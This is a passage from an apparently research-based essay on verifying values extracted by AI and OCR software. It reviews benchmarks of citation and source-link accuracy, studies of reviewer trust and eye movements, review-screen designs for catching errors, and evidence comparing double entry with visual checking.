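| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

The columns use different scales, so the gap between them isn't an exact rate of bad links. Still, readers couldn't infer the differences in the last column from the answer scores. Sloppy drawing explained only 1% to 5% of the failures. Much more often, the model had cited the wrong page or the wrong element on the page.

Extraction systems find the right page much more reliably than the right words. In *ExtractBench*, a LlamaIndex benchmark that ranked the company's own product first, the best system scored 84.9% for pages and 46.4% for exact words. A location counted only if the value was also right. General-purpose models and coding agents scored zero because they returned no locations by default. *ExStrucTiny* (2026) found a similar gap, with a best page accuracy of 84.3% and a best box overlap of 14.4%. Newer models probably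 do better than those tested. For now, it is realistic to ask a vendor for links that open the right page, but links that mark the right cell need testing.

Studies of chatbot citations show that a link can work even when the source doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), links from 12 of 14 models worked more than 94% of the time, but the share of facts that the cited page supported ranged from 24% to 77%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 legal citations from 15 models and found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real law that didn't support the statement, and 1.6% pointed to a law that doesn't exist. Checking only that each law exists would have caught about one in 30 of the incorrect citations.

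The rates are lower in some fields. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), one AI judge found that 11% of real biomedical citations pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim, and another found 16%. All of the models tested had to choose from many possible sources, whereas extraction software usually has one document, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for invoices.

### Citations raise trust, and few people check them

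In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, people saw no citations, one or five. The citations were relevant links for some people and links picked at random from other people's questions for the rest.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, but still about 0.13 points higher than with no citations.

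According to the abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. The standard errors are about 0.09, so a gap of 0.13 could be due to chance. The regression also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

People checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), which is more worrying for anyone who designs a review screen. Moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address was enough to count as a check. Those who checked trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they already had doubts. When people had checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

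The researchers sent each finished answer to a search engine and attached the top results, so even the relevant links weren't the chatbot's sources. This is like linking a value to its source by searching the page for 869. Reviewers whose job is to check values will presumably look at the links more often than these participants did. The study also measured trust rather than errors caught, so it can't show how many wrong values reviewers would miss because of a bad link.

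### Pointers in place of typed numbers

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method that avoids searching the source for each value. The model writes a pointer to a data field wherever a number should go, and software replaces the pointer with the field's contents. For Jelmoli, the model would write a code for "Scope 3, 2020" and the software would copy in 533. Because the software copies the number, the model can't mistype it, and the pointer also serves as the source link.

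The researchers tried this on summaries of basketball games, whose statistics contain many repeated small numbers. They judged more than 99% of the pointers correct. A simple search that matched numbers to fields afterwards was right only 35% of the time for one model's summaries and 46% for the other's.

Sixty people checked summaries against the statistics. In half of the summaries, they could hover over a number to see the name of its field and highlight it in the table. This cut the average time by about 20%, from 2.50 minutes to 1.98. People also felt more confident, but they were no more likely to spot errors.

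That result is disappointing because the test should have favoured the pointers. The researchers created each error by swapping one pointer for another with a similar value, so the label shown on hovering named the wrong field. In a practice example, the text gave Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37, and the label showed that 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage. Anyone who read the label could have caught the error without searching the table. But each person checked only four summaries, about half of them without errors, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement.

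If a field calls for a year other than 2019, a pointer to "Scope 3, 2019" would copy that cell's value, 869, exactly and produce a working link to the wrong cell. Software can compare the year in the pointer with the year in the field's definition and flag the mismatch before a reviewer sees it. This requires a correctly rebuilt table. If OCR has already misread 533 as 583, the pointer will copy 583.

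### Values that no highlight can support

When the extracted value is "not reported", the source may have no words to highlight. On a form, the screen can mark the printed label and the blank space beside it. A sentence such as "we did not calculate Scope 3 emissions" can be highlighted like any other evidence. The difficulty comes when a 60-page report never mentions the subject, because there is no passage to link to.

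For such a report, the screen can show the search instead of a location. An entry might look like this:

| Search for Scope 3 emissions, 2020 | |
|---|---|
| Pages read | 1–58 of 60 |
| Pages the OCR couldn't read | 59, 60 |
| "Scope 3" | 0 matches |
| "Value chain" | 3 matches, no figures |
| "Business travel" | 1 match, page 44 |

A reviewer can check the four passages and the two unread pages in a couple of minutes, and may notice that the software never searched for "indirect emissions". The entries must come from the software's activity log, because a model's own account of its search can be wrong too. The list of unread pages is needed because the missing item may be in a passage the models never processed, as in Gun's covenant study. Until someone has checked those gaps, "not found" is a more accurate label than "not reported".

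For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) coded 111 papers, backing each positive grade with an exact quote and checking absences with targeted searches of the full text. A search can't prove that something is missing, since the document may use an unexpected term, but it gives a second person something definite to check.

Some positive values, such as a count of all the sites in a report, also depend on the whole document, so highlighting one sentence would make the evidence look narrower than it is.

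### Testing links separately from values

A team can test its links on a sample of documents in which someone has marked the correct value and its location for each field. Values and locations need separate scores. ExtractBench gives no credit for a correctly placed box when the extracted value is wrong. That makes sense for ranking products, but those are the cases in which reviewers most need good links.

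| Question | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Is there a link? | Count the filled fields that have one. |
| Does it open the right page? | Compare it with the marked page. |
| Does it mark the right cell? | Compare it with the marked cell, and report repeated values separately. |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | Show a person only the highlighted area and ask for the value, unit and year. |
| Does it expose errors? | For wrong values, ask whether the highlighted area reveals the mistake. |
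| Was "not reported" justified? | Have a person search a sample of whole documents. |

In their clinical study, Zhang and colleagues ran their checks in sequence and reported every result as a share of all claims, so readers can easily see whether links fail because they are absent, inexact or insufficient.

Box overlap, a common measure, divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the answer key marks one cell in a table of 40 equal cells, a box around the whole table scores only 0.025, even though the whole table may be the most useful evidence for a reviewer. The sufficiency test avoids this problem.

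Software can handle some of these checks exactly, such as whether a quote appears on the page or whether the column heading matches the field's year. Using a language model to judge whether the source supports a value is riskier. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gave GPT-5 legal citations with deliberately wrong page numbers. In about two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation, it based its justification on text that wasn't on the page. Before relying on a model for this check, a team should move some correct links one row down or one column left and count how many of the altered links the model still approves.

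A sample of 200 links is enough for a first test. If 10% of them are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is roughly 6% to 14%. That is precise enough to identify a badly broken system, but not to distinguish two vendors whose error rates differ by two points.

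## Screen layouts that make reviewers compare

A source link that opens the right cell doesn't help if the reviewer presses "accept" without looking at the cell, and the usual review screen makes that easy. It shows the document beside a list of fields that are already filled in, with an "accept" button below them. A reviewer can clear a form of 20 fields by pressing Enter 20 times without looking at the document. The software then logs 20 accepted values, just as it would for a careful reviewer who had found nothing wrong.

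*Visual checking* means looking at a recorded value and its source to judge whether they match. Some layouts make it hard for reviewers to finish without doing this. These layouts catch different kinds of error, and most have had little testing.

### Where people look when they enter numbers

The closest eye-tracking evidence comes from number entry, where people copy a number from one part of a screen to another. In *The Effect Of Interface Type On Visual Error Checking Behavior*, Wiseman, Borghouts and colleagues had 22 people copy 180 numbers each and recorded where they looked between the last key press and pressing Enter. In 75% of trials, people confirmed the number without a final look at their copy. They looked at both the original and their copy in 21% of trials, and only at their copy in 4%.

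People skipped the final look 68% of the time when they were only copying numbers, and about 78% of the time when they were also playing Tetris, as they did for two-thirds of the numbers. Everyone did the trials without Tetris first, so boredom may explain some of the increase.

Skipping the final look was understandable, because only about 1.4% of the entries were wrong and people may have watched the digits as they typed. Someone checking the output of good extraction software is in much the same position, since nearly every value is right and looking again rarely finds an error.

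Telling people to check doesn't solve this. In an earlier experiment that Wiseman and colleagues cite, participants asked to double-check their entries caught only 36% of their errors. The researchers then had people enter a third number that the software could calculate from the other two, and mismatches exposed every error.

A control that people can't operate without looking works better than an instruction to look. *Number Entry Interfaces and Their Effects on Error Detection* (Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox, 2011) compared a numeric keypad with up and down keys that raise or lower the displayed number. *Designing number entry user interfaces* (Oladimeji, 2014) appears to give a fuller account of the same experiment. Each participant entered 100 numbers with each interface, and on four occasions late in each set, the software doubled a key press to test whether people noticed.

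| Average per person | Keypad | Up and down keys |
|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the keys | 271 s | 186 s |
| Time looking at the display | 26 s | 553 s |
| Errors left uncorrected | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Time per number | 1.7 s | 8.8 s |

People have to watch the number change to reach 5.84 with up and down keys, whereas they can type it on a keypad without looking at the result. The errors that remained were also much smaller with the up and down keys. People left out the decimal point 28 times with the keypad and never with the other keys, where the display always included it.

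One participant made far more errors than anyone else. Without that person, the averages were 3.6 and 1.6, and the difference in the first 80 numbers, before the doubled key presses began, was no longer statistically significant. The more careful method also took five times as long. Entering invoice totals with arrow keys would be impractical, but a review screen can apply the same principle by making the reviewer's response depend on something in the source.

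### The value and its source as a pair

The simplest screen shows one value at a time, directly below an image of the place it came from, and the reviewer decides whether the two are the same or different. Tu, Oladimeji and colleagues (2015), in *Employing Number-Based Graphical Representations to Enhance the Effects of Visual Check*, measured how well people make that judgement when they have nothing else to do. Sixteen people compared pairs of numbers, half of which were identical. They took 2.3 seconds per pair on average and got 2% wrong. In this test and a parallel one with shapes instead of digits, people misjudged 3% of the pairs that differed and 1% of the identical ones.

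People catch about 97% of mismatches when the question makes them compare two values, but only 36% of their own typing errors when they are merely asked to double-check. This gap overstates the benefit of the question, because half of the pairs differed, which keeps people alert, while typing errors are rare and the typist has already missed the remaining ones once. Still, the 97% figure suggests that a reviewer who actually compares two short numbers will seldom get it wrong.

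Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent nearly a minute on each emissions figure. Matching the digits probably took very little of that time, so most of it must have gone on finding the right cell and working out whether the figure met the rules. Showing the extracted value beside its source removes much of the search, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it's the right number.

Longer numbers also took more time and led to more mistakes. People needed 1.4 seconds for numbers of two or three digits and 3.2 seconds for numbers of seven or eight. Splitting a 22-character bank account number into groups of four, in both the image and the value, would probably help.

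In *Improving Form-Based Data Entry with Image Snippets*, Dell, Breit and colleagues tested image crops with real forms. Their software, Snippets, cuts a photographed form into its fields and puts each piece next to an entry box. It also reads tick boxes and tallies automatically, so people typed six of the 15 fields and checked the other nine. In the comparison condition, they typed all 15 from paper.

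| 26 people, desktop computer | From paper | With Snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per form | 60.8 | 42.8 |
| Wrong fields per form | 0.26 | 0.35 |

People made more errors with the crops, though the difference wasn't statistically significant and most errors came from handwriting that people couldn't read in either condition. The study therefore doesn't show that crops are harmless, let alone that they help people find mistakes. It also doesn't separate the effect of the crops from that of the filled-in values. Dell and colleagues think much of the time saved came from not having to look back and forth. That is plausible, but typing nine fewer fields would save time on any screen. Five professional data entry workers in Bangalore took 80.9 seconds per form with Snippets and 84.9 from paper, a much smaller gain.

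Designers often recommend showing the value in the same format as the source, which makes a wrong digit easier to see but can hide a wrong conversion. Suppose an invoice from a British supplier is dated 04/03/2026, meaning 4 March, but the machine has stored 3 April. If the screen displays the stored date as 04/03/2026 to match the source, the two look identical and the reviewer will accept the error. The same thing happens when 533 tonnes is stored as 533 kilograms and the screen shows only the digits. A safer layout puts the text as the machine read it, "04/03/2026", above the value that will go into the database, "3 April 2026".

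Tu and colleagues also tried to make mismatches stand out by drawing each number as a shape. Each digit has a fixed place on a circle, and lines connect the digits in order, so 6.8 and 68 produce different shapes. When copying numbers, people who saw these shapes next to both the original and their own entry got 1.0% of entries wrong, compared with 2.5% for people who saw only digits. The people who saw shapes took 38% longer. Each group had only 16 people, and ten people made all 41 errors in the digits-only group, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

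The idea has a more basic flaw for scanned documents. In the experiment, the software had the original number and could draw its shape correctly. On a review screen, it would have to draw the original's shape from the OCR text, so a misread digit would appear in both shapes.

### Drawing the extracted data over the original

Checking a 40-cell results table one cell at a time takes 40 separate decisions, so a designer might let reviewers compare the whole table at once. Gleicher and colleagues (2011) distinguished three ways to display a comparison: placing the two things side by side, laying one over the other, or showing the computed difference. *Comparative Layouts Revisited* (L'Yi, Jo and Seo, 2020) reviewed 127 papers that used these layouts, 15 of which had tested them on people.

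The boundaries between these categories are loose. L'Yi and colleagues found that one paper classed a bar chart with paired bars as a side-by-side display, while another classed it as an overlay. In his later notes, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Considerations for Visualizing Comparison*, Gleicher advises readers not to worry too much about the definitions.

L'Yi and colleagues add a distinction that is more useful for a review screen, between placing two whole charts side by side and placing each item next to its counterpart. In experiments with charts, people compared individual items much better when the matching items were adjacent. With two whole charts, they first had to work out which items belonged together.

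A review screen that puts the printed table on the left and the extracted table on the right has the same drawback. To check Jelmoli's Scope 3 figure for 2020, the reviewer has to find that cell in both tables, and could read the wrong row in either. Printing each extracted value in small type directly under the matching cell of the original avoids this. The table gets twice as tall, but the reviewer can work through it row by row.

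An overlay draws the extracted values on top of the original. For a line chart, the software redraws the line from the extracted points, in a bright colour and at the same scale. If it misread the axis, the whole line will be too high or too low. A single wrong point will stick out. Reviewers could check a chart with 60 points in a few seconds, without reading any numbers.

Researchers have generally considered overlays better for small differences, though in some more recent experiments people compared overall features better with side-by-side charts. Neither result comes from people looking for extraction errors. When a chart is redrawn from the extracted values, its line should match the original, so any visible gap suggests an error. Spotting a gap seems easier than most of the tasks in the experiments.

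Overlays are much less suitable for printed numbers, because 583 printed over 533 is illegible. Dell and colleagues had this problem with an earlier design that kept the form whole and printed the entered values over it in blue. The markings partly hid what was on the paper, which made the automatic readings difficult to check. They discarded the design. Switching back and forth between the original and the redrawn table would avoid covering anything, and a digit that changes should catch the eye. L'Yi and colleagues treat such transitions as a separate type of layout.

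Where the software draws the values matters even more. Suppose it has extracted 869, the 2019 figure, as Jelmoli's Scope 3 emissions for 2020. If it draws 869 at the place the number came from, the two will match and the value will look correct. If it draws 869 at the row and column for 2020 Scope 3 emissions, the number will appear over the printed 533, and the mismatch will be obvious. An overlay can therefore expose a value from the wrong cell only if the software positions it by the field's row and column rather than by the source link.

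A computed difference is the easiest display to read because the software colours the digits that don't match. But the software has to read the picture first, so it is comparing two machine readings. That is worthwhile if the readings come from different systems, but if both contain the same mistake, the screen will show no difference.

### Many images of the same value

Grouped checking reverses the usual arrangement by keeping the value fixed and varying the source. The software collects the images of all the fields it has read as a particular value, such as "Female" or 17, and shows them together under that value. The reviewer clicks on any image that doesn't belong and accepts the rest as a group.

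*Shreddr* (Chen, Kannan and colleagues, 2012) used this approach to digitize paper forms for organizations with little money. It cut photographed forms into single fields and sent the pieces to online workers. ScaleHub, a vendor, likewise groups similar handwritten snippets before people type them in. Some forms software groups single characters, so that a 1 among a page of 7s stands out.

In theory, grouping values can greatly reduce the work. Checking 1,000 values one by one takes 1,000 decisions, while checking them in groups of 20 takes 50 screens plus a click for each wrong value. Actual times are harder to find. Dell and colleagues point out that nobody could reliably time Shreddr's workers, because they can step away from a task at any moment. In the Snippets study, a participant said the best method was to fill in the same column for all four forms before moving to the next, because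 this meant less mental switching.

Grouping may also help reviewers stay alert when errors are rare. If 1% of the values are wrong, a reviewer who sees one value at a time will find an error on about one screen in 100. With groups of 20, about 18% of screens will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰), or about one in every five or six. The benefit to alertness is a guess, since reviewers still have to spot one wrong image among many.

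Very large groups are probably a mistake. In *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues found that online workers who labelled faces became markedly less accurate and missed more as the number of faces in a picture rose, up to 14. The kind of item matters too. In *Counting with the Crowd*, Marcus, Karger and colleagues asked workers to estimate how many items in a collection fitted a description, which worked well for images and less well for text. Grouping may therefore suit handwritten digits, which are close to images, better than lines of an address, which have to be read.

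Grouping needs values that recur. Tick boxes, country names and single digits do, but invoice totals hardly ever do. It also exposes only some kinds of error:

| What has gone wrong | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| One printed 17 read as 11 | A 17 among the 11s |
| Every 17 in a certain typeface read as 11 | Many identical 17s under the heading "11" |
| An 11 taken from the wrong row | An 11 among the 11s |
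| A field wrongly left empty | Nothing, unless the empty fields form a group |

In the second case, no image looks odd next to its neighbours, so the reviewer has to compare the images with the heading as well as with each other. In the third case, the reviewer cannot detect the error from the image, because the image does contain an 11. Showing the row and column headings in each image would help, but the group would be slower to scan because the images would no longer look alike.

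InformationWeek's *OpenFDA Backstory* describes how Captricity, a commercial service, protects patients' privacy by splitting up images of forms so that online workers see only isolated fields. However, a worker who sees only "17" can't tell whether it is an age or a dose.

Showing empty fields in groups is an underused way to find values that the software missed. On a fixed form, the software can show 20 supposedly blank boxes together, so any handwriting stands out. Few other ways to find omissions take so little effort. This method doesn't work for reports, where a missing value could be on any page.

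### Answering by clicking on the source

The screen can prompt the reviewer to click on the Scope 3 emissions for 2020 instead of asking whether the extracted value, 869, is right. The software then compares the clicked cell with the one the machine used. It accepts the value if the cells match and otherwise shows the reviewer both to choose between.

If a reviewer asked to find a value clicks the same table cell that the machine chose, that is decent evidence that they looked for it. A random click on a table of 40 cells would match the machine's choice only one time in 40. A log of "accept" presses can't provide this evidence, because someone who presses "accept" without looking agrees with the machine every time.

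Having reviewers click the cell that contains the value works as a check only if they don't know the machine's answer. If the cell is already highlighted, clicking it is the same as pressing "accept". To avoid anchoring, the screen should show only the field name until the reviewer clicks. The task then resembles retyping the value independently but takes less effort.

Clicking also makes corrections easy, because the software copies 533 from the cell and the reviewer doesn't have to type it. This prevents new typing errors. Beck and colleagues observed that people were reluctant to reject a value when they had to type in the right figure, and clicking should reduce that reluctance. But the software copies the OCR text, including any misread digits, so the copied text needs to appear next to an image of the cell for a final comparison.

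HANSEL, the tool that Zhang and colleagues built for checking web agents, comes closest to this design. It lets users correct a mistake where they notice it. If an agent looked for apartments in the wrong city, for example, the user can change the city on the saved search page and get the right results there, without restarting the task. The tool has to choose the right pages first, and in a technical test it found 86.3% of the pages that people had marked as necessary evidence, so a user who relied on its selection would miss about one in seven.

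Dell and colleagues discarded a design in which people clicked on a field in the image of the form to open a small window for the value. Opening the window took so long that the method was almost as slow as ordinary data entry. People also found typing directly on the form confusing, and they accidentally skipped fields because the screen didn't show which one came next. A click-based review screen should therefore present one field at a time, in a fixed order, and accept the click itself as the answer.

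When the document doesn't give a value, the reviewer has nothing to click on, so the screen needs a "not here" button that is as easy to reach as the table. For sums and other calculated values, the reviewer needs to click each figure that went into them.

### Text that no field has used

All of these designs start from a list of fields, so they are weak at finding what the machine has left out. Document-first review starts from the page instead. The software marks the text it has used, and the reviewer looks through the rest for anything important it may have missed.

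The method suits short documents best. On a one-page invoice, most of the leftover text is the supplier's address, bank details and payment terms, so a delivery note number will stand out. In a 60-page report with 40 extracted values, almost every sentence is left over. The software could narrow the leftover text to numbers with the right unit, or to lines that contain a word from an empty field's name, but it would then miss values that use unexpected terms.

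Marking the used text may backfire. In Levy and colleagues' study of medical notes, people found fewer of the missing concepts when the software had already marked others. In a design that Dell and colleagues discarded, a field's outline changed from orange to green once someone had dealt with it. People still skipped fields and couldn't tell which ones the software had filled in.

The opposite colouring, with used text in grey and leftovers in black, seems more promising because it draws the reviewer's eye to what still needs attention. The interface could also require the reviewer to assign each leftover number to a field or mark it as irrelevant. That would be tedious for more than a dozen or so numbers, but it would give the search a clear end.

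Unused numbers in the source can reveal wrong values as well as missing ones. If the machine extracts 869 for 2020 when the correct value is 533, the 533 remains unused, and a single unused number in the middle of a table looks suspicious. Software that marks text by searching for matching values could hide this clue, because it would grey out every 533 if another field had that value.

### Buttons, focus and shortcuts

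An "accept all" button removes most of the benefit of these layouts because it lets reviewers accept values without comparing them. Suppose a reviewer compares five of a form's 20 fields, catches 97% of the errors in those five, and then accepts everything. If errors are equally likely in every field, the reviewer catches about 24% of the form's errors. The log shows 20 accepted values, so nobody can tell later which five the reviewer checked.

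Bulk acceptance is reasonable when the screen has shown the reviewer everything it covers, as in a group of 20 small images. It is also reasonable for fields that nobody intends to check, as long as they have a separate button and the database records them as unreviewed.

Many forms start with the focus on "accept", so that pressing Enter accepts the value and moves to the next. That default seems risky, because people in Wiseman and colleagues' experiment often pressed Enter without a final look. An alternative is to have one key for "same" and another for "different", with neither selected in advance. The screen should also ignore key presses until the next source image has loaded, so that a fast reviewer can't accept a value before seeing the image.

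Fixed keys and a quick way to undo the last answer are probably better than swapping the two keys at random to keep reviewers from falling into a rhythm. If 990 of 1,000 values are right and swapping makes a reviewer hit the wrong key 1% of the time, the reviewer will reject about ten correct values, as many as there are errors to find.

Keyboard shortcuts have a similar trade-off. Oladimeji's participants clicked on a keypad with a mouse and spent about ten times as long looking at the keys as at the number. With two keys under their resting fingers, reviewers could keep their eyes on the source, but they could also accept 20 values in five seconds. Shortcuts are therefore probably most helpful when the value and its source are already in view, and most harmful when opening the source takes an extra click.

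### An invoice, step by step

Of these designs, only showing the source beside the value has been tested much on AI extractions, in the studies by Beck, Irons and colleagues. Gallifant and colleagues tested a screen with highlighted passages, but changed too many things at once to isolate the layout's effect. HANSEL tested correcting answers on the source, but the answers came from web agents and were not extracted fields. Grouped checking comes from work on handwritten forms. Support for redrawn tables and charts, clicking to confirm a field, and marking unused text is inferred from other tasks, so a screen that combines these designs is a proposal.

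Suppose the software has read this invented invoice, which is dated 04/03/2026 and has "Delivery note 4578" printed at the top:

| Item | Quantity | Unit price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinges | 12 | €4.00 | €48.00 |
| Door handles | 3 | €15.00 | €45.00 |
| Net total | | | €93.00 |
| VAT, 20% | | | €18.60 |
| Amount due | | | €111.60 |

It has made five mistakes, far more than usual for one page. It wrongly recorded the date as 3 April, the quantity of door handles as 12 and the amount due as €117.60. It also entered an order number, 2231, that is not on the page, and left the delivery note number empty.

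The reviewer begins with the fields that stand alone on the page. For the amount due, the screen shows an image of the printed line above the extracted value, €117.60, with the decimal points aligned. The reviewer sees a printed 1 above the extracted 7 and presses "different". For the date, the screen shows the image, the extracted text and the date it was interpreted as, "3 April 2026". The digits in the image and the text match, so the reviewer will notice the error only if they know that this supplier writes the day first.

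The order number has no location on the page, so there is no image to pair it with. Instead, the screen shows the whole invoice with a prompt to click on the order number. The invoice doesn't have one, so the reviewer presses "not here".

For items in the table, the screen hides the machine's value until the reviewer has selected one. When the screen asks for the quantity of door handles, the reviewer clicks on the 3 in the table. The screen then shows the machine's value, 12, and marks the cell it came from, which is in the row above. The reviewer keeps the 3, and the software copies it into the field. If the screen had shown an image of the 12 with "12" below it, the reviewer could easily have pressed "same" because the two match.

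Next, text already assigned to a field turns grey. The supplier's address, the bank details and "Delivery note 4578" stay black. The reviewer drags 4578 to the empty field.

Finally, the software multiplies each quantity by its price and adds up the amounts. It does this after the review so that reviewers don't rely on it to find errors. If the reviewer had missed the 12, this check would have caught it, because 12 door handles at €15.00 each don't cost €45.00.

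| Error | Step that exposes it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit in the amount due | Same or different, then the sums | The OCR text replaces the image |
| Quantity from the wrong row | Click on the cell, then the sums | The reviewer misreads the row too, in a table without prices |
| Day and month swapped | Same or different | The reviewer doesn't know the supplier's date format |
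| Invented order number | Click on the source | The reviewer clicks on some other long number |
| Missing delivery note number | Unused text | The number is on another page |

Asking for a click on every field would slow reviewers down and add little for most fields. An invoice number that occurs once on the page needs only the pair. The click is worth the extra time in tables, where several similar numbers sit close together and the machine can easily pick the wrong one.

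## Entering the value before seeing the machine's answer

The surest way to stop an extracted value from influencing a reviewer is to hide it until the reviewer has read the source and entered a value. Software then compares the two entries. If they match, the value goes into the database, and if they differ, somebody looks at the table again. Data-entry offices call this *double entry* and have used it for decades, usually with two typists.

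People who work this way don't have to notice errors, because the software finds every mismatch. A wrong value gets through only if both entries contain the same mistake or somebody settles a mismatch wrongly.

### How often two entries share a mistake

Suppose a person gets 3% of the values wrong and the machine gets 4% wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.12% of the values, or 12 in 10,000. Most of those 12 may still show up as mismatches, because the two wrong values can differ. For example, a three-digit number with one wrong digit can be wrong in 27 ways, so two random errors like this match only one time in 27. A yes-or-no field has only one wrong answer, so the two entries would match in all 12 cases and the comparison would miss the errors.

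Real errors are rarely independent, because some values are hard for everyone. A smudged 3 can look like an 8 to both a typist and OCR software. Suppose that 90% of the values are easy, and that the person and the machine each get 1% of these wrong. On the other 10%, the person gets 21% wrong and the machine 31%. Their overall error rates are still 3% and 4%, but they now get the same value wrong far more often.

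| Per 10,000 values | Independent errors | Errors concentrated in hard values |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong | 300 | 300 |
| Machine wrong | 400 | 400 |
| Both wrong | 12 | 66 |
| Only one wrong | 676 | 568 |

With *h* for the person's overall error rate and *e* for the machine's,

share of values both get wrong = *he* + covariance of their error rates across values

The covariance is positive when the same values are hard for both the person and the machine. Both also tend to misread such values in the same way, such as reading a smudged 533 as 583, so more of the 66 errors will match.

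Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make programs reliable by having several people write the same program and comparing the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via n version programming* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's test of the idea, in which 27 students each wrote a program to the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

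### Typing the data twice

In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 students to enter 30 data sheets each using double entry, visual checking or single entry. Visual checking left about 31 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry. Two-thirds of the students who checked visually got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how reliable a questionnaire is.

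The ratio is so large partly because double entry leaves almost no errors to divide by. In *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues had 38 students check 680 entries that contained planted errors. On average, about 0.5 errors remained after double entry, 1.1 after an administrator read the sheets aloud to the student, and 12.4 after visual checking. Visual checking left 26 times as many errors as double entry, but a few more errors in the double-entry group would have halved that ratio, so the difference of 12 errors in 680 entries is easier to interpret.

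Double entry might be more accurate simply because it takes longer. Erosa, Anderson and colleagues (2012), in *Visual Checking*, tried to rule this out with the same kind of task. Double entry took 39.5 minutes, reading aloud 34.8 and visual checking 28.0. They concluded that double entry was still more accurate after controlling for time, but their analysis looks mistaken. The adjusted scores rise almost exactly in line with the minutes spent, as they would if the researchers had compared the scores predicted from time alone. Subtracting those predictions from the raw scores leaves double entry about four entries ahead of visual checking, but the raw differences weren't statistically significant.

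*Double Entry* (Maxim, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) reports a much smaller advantage for double entry in a later experiment with 101 students. Compared with double entry, visual checking left 2.4 times as many errors, reading the sheets aloud to oneself left twice as many, and listening to a partner left 4.7 times as many. Double entry took 45% longer than visual checking. Maxim and colleagues also report that in Barchard and Verenikina's 2013 experiment, visual checking and reading aloud left only 20% more errors than double entry. That figure fits poorly with the results of the two posters that Verenikina co-wrote. All of these studies come from the same laboratory, and some probably share participants, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

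In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) gave 412 students data with planted errors. Whenever students using double entry made a mistake, they had made the two entries match each other instead of the original sheet, and sometimes they introduced a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest that a new person could correct the mismatches. The interface can also show an image of the source, ask for the value printed there, and accept a value that differs from both entries.

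### What two typists showed about shared errors

*A comparison of error detection rates* (Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues, 2003) tested double entry on 560 forms from a Japanese kidney transplant registry. Two operators typed the forms once, making 358 errors in 104,720 fields (0.34%). The researchers then compared typing the forms a second time with having one operator read the typed data aloud while another checked it against the form.

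| Errors detected | By a different operator | By the same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 88.3% | 69.0% |
| Reading aloud | 59.5% | 39.9% |

Double entry took 74.8 hours in total and reading aloud took 57.9, so the better method cost 29% more time.

These figures also give a rough measure of how far the errors were from independent. If the two operators were equally accurate and their mistakes were unrelated, the second would have repeated at most about 0.34% of the first's errors. Double entry caught 88.3% of the errors, so the second operator seems to have repeated nearly 12%, about 34 times as many as independence predicts. Operators who retyped their own work repeated 31%. Some of these errors may have been mismatches that somebody settled wrongly, but illegible handwriting probably caused many.

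If a reviewer repeated 12% of the errors of a machine that gets 4% of values wrong, about 48 wrong values in 10,000 would go undetected. The 12% rate may not hold for machine extraction, though, because all of these people checked human typing, often their own, and each value had a fixed place on a form. Extraction software makes different mistakes from a typist, which should reduce the overlap with the reviewer's errors. But a person and a machine can misread a confusing table in the same way, and a second reading won't fix that.

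### Values that take judgement

Survey and census offices face a similar choice when clerks turn written answers into codes, such as an occupation code for "looks after the till". In *dependent verification*, a second clerk sees the first clerk's code and decides whether it is right. In *independent verification*, the second clerk codes the answer without seeing the first code. Survey statisticians generally consider dependent verification the weaker check, because verifiers tend to accept a plausible code. In independent verification, two clerks can reasonably choose different codes, so a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong, or even that either is. The office then needs a third opinion or a clearer rule.

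Extracting data from clinical trials also takes judgement. In *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues had two pairs of reviewers extract data from 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders. In one pair, both reviewers extracted the data independently and then settled their differences. In the other, one reviewer extracted the data and the other verified it. The pair that used verification made 21.7% more errors but took about a third less time.

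The 21.7% is a relative difference. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes it as a risk difference, which would mean about 22 more errors per 100 items, but the actual gap is much smaller. The paper also reports that independent extraction took 49 minutes longer on average and that the choice of method barely changed the pooled treatment effects. The final data from the two pairs agreed on only 28% of items, which suggests that many disagreements were about interpretation or level of detail. In the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, independent extraction also did only one or two percentage points better than verification.

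The advantage of a second entry therefore shrinks from perhaps thirtyfold for typed numbers to about a fifth for facts from clinical trials. Typing slips are mostly random, so two people seldom make the same one. But if a trial report is unclear about which patients its authors counted, two people may well misread it the same way, and discussing it won't necessarily lead them to the right answer.

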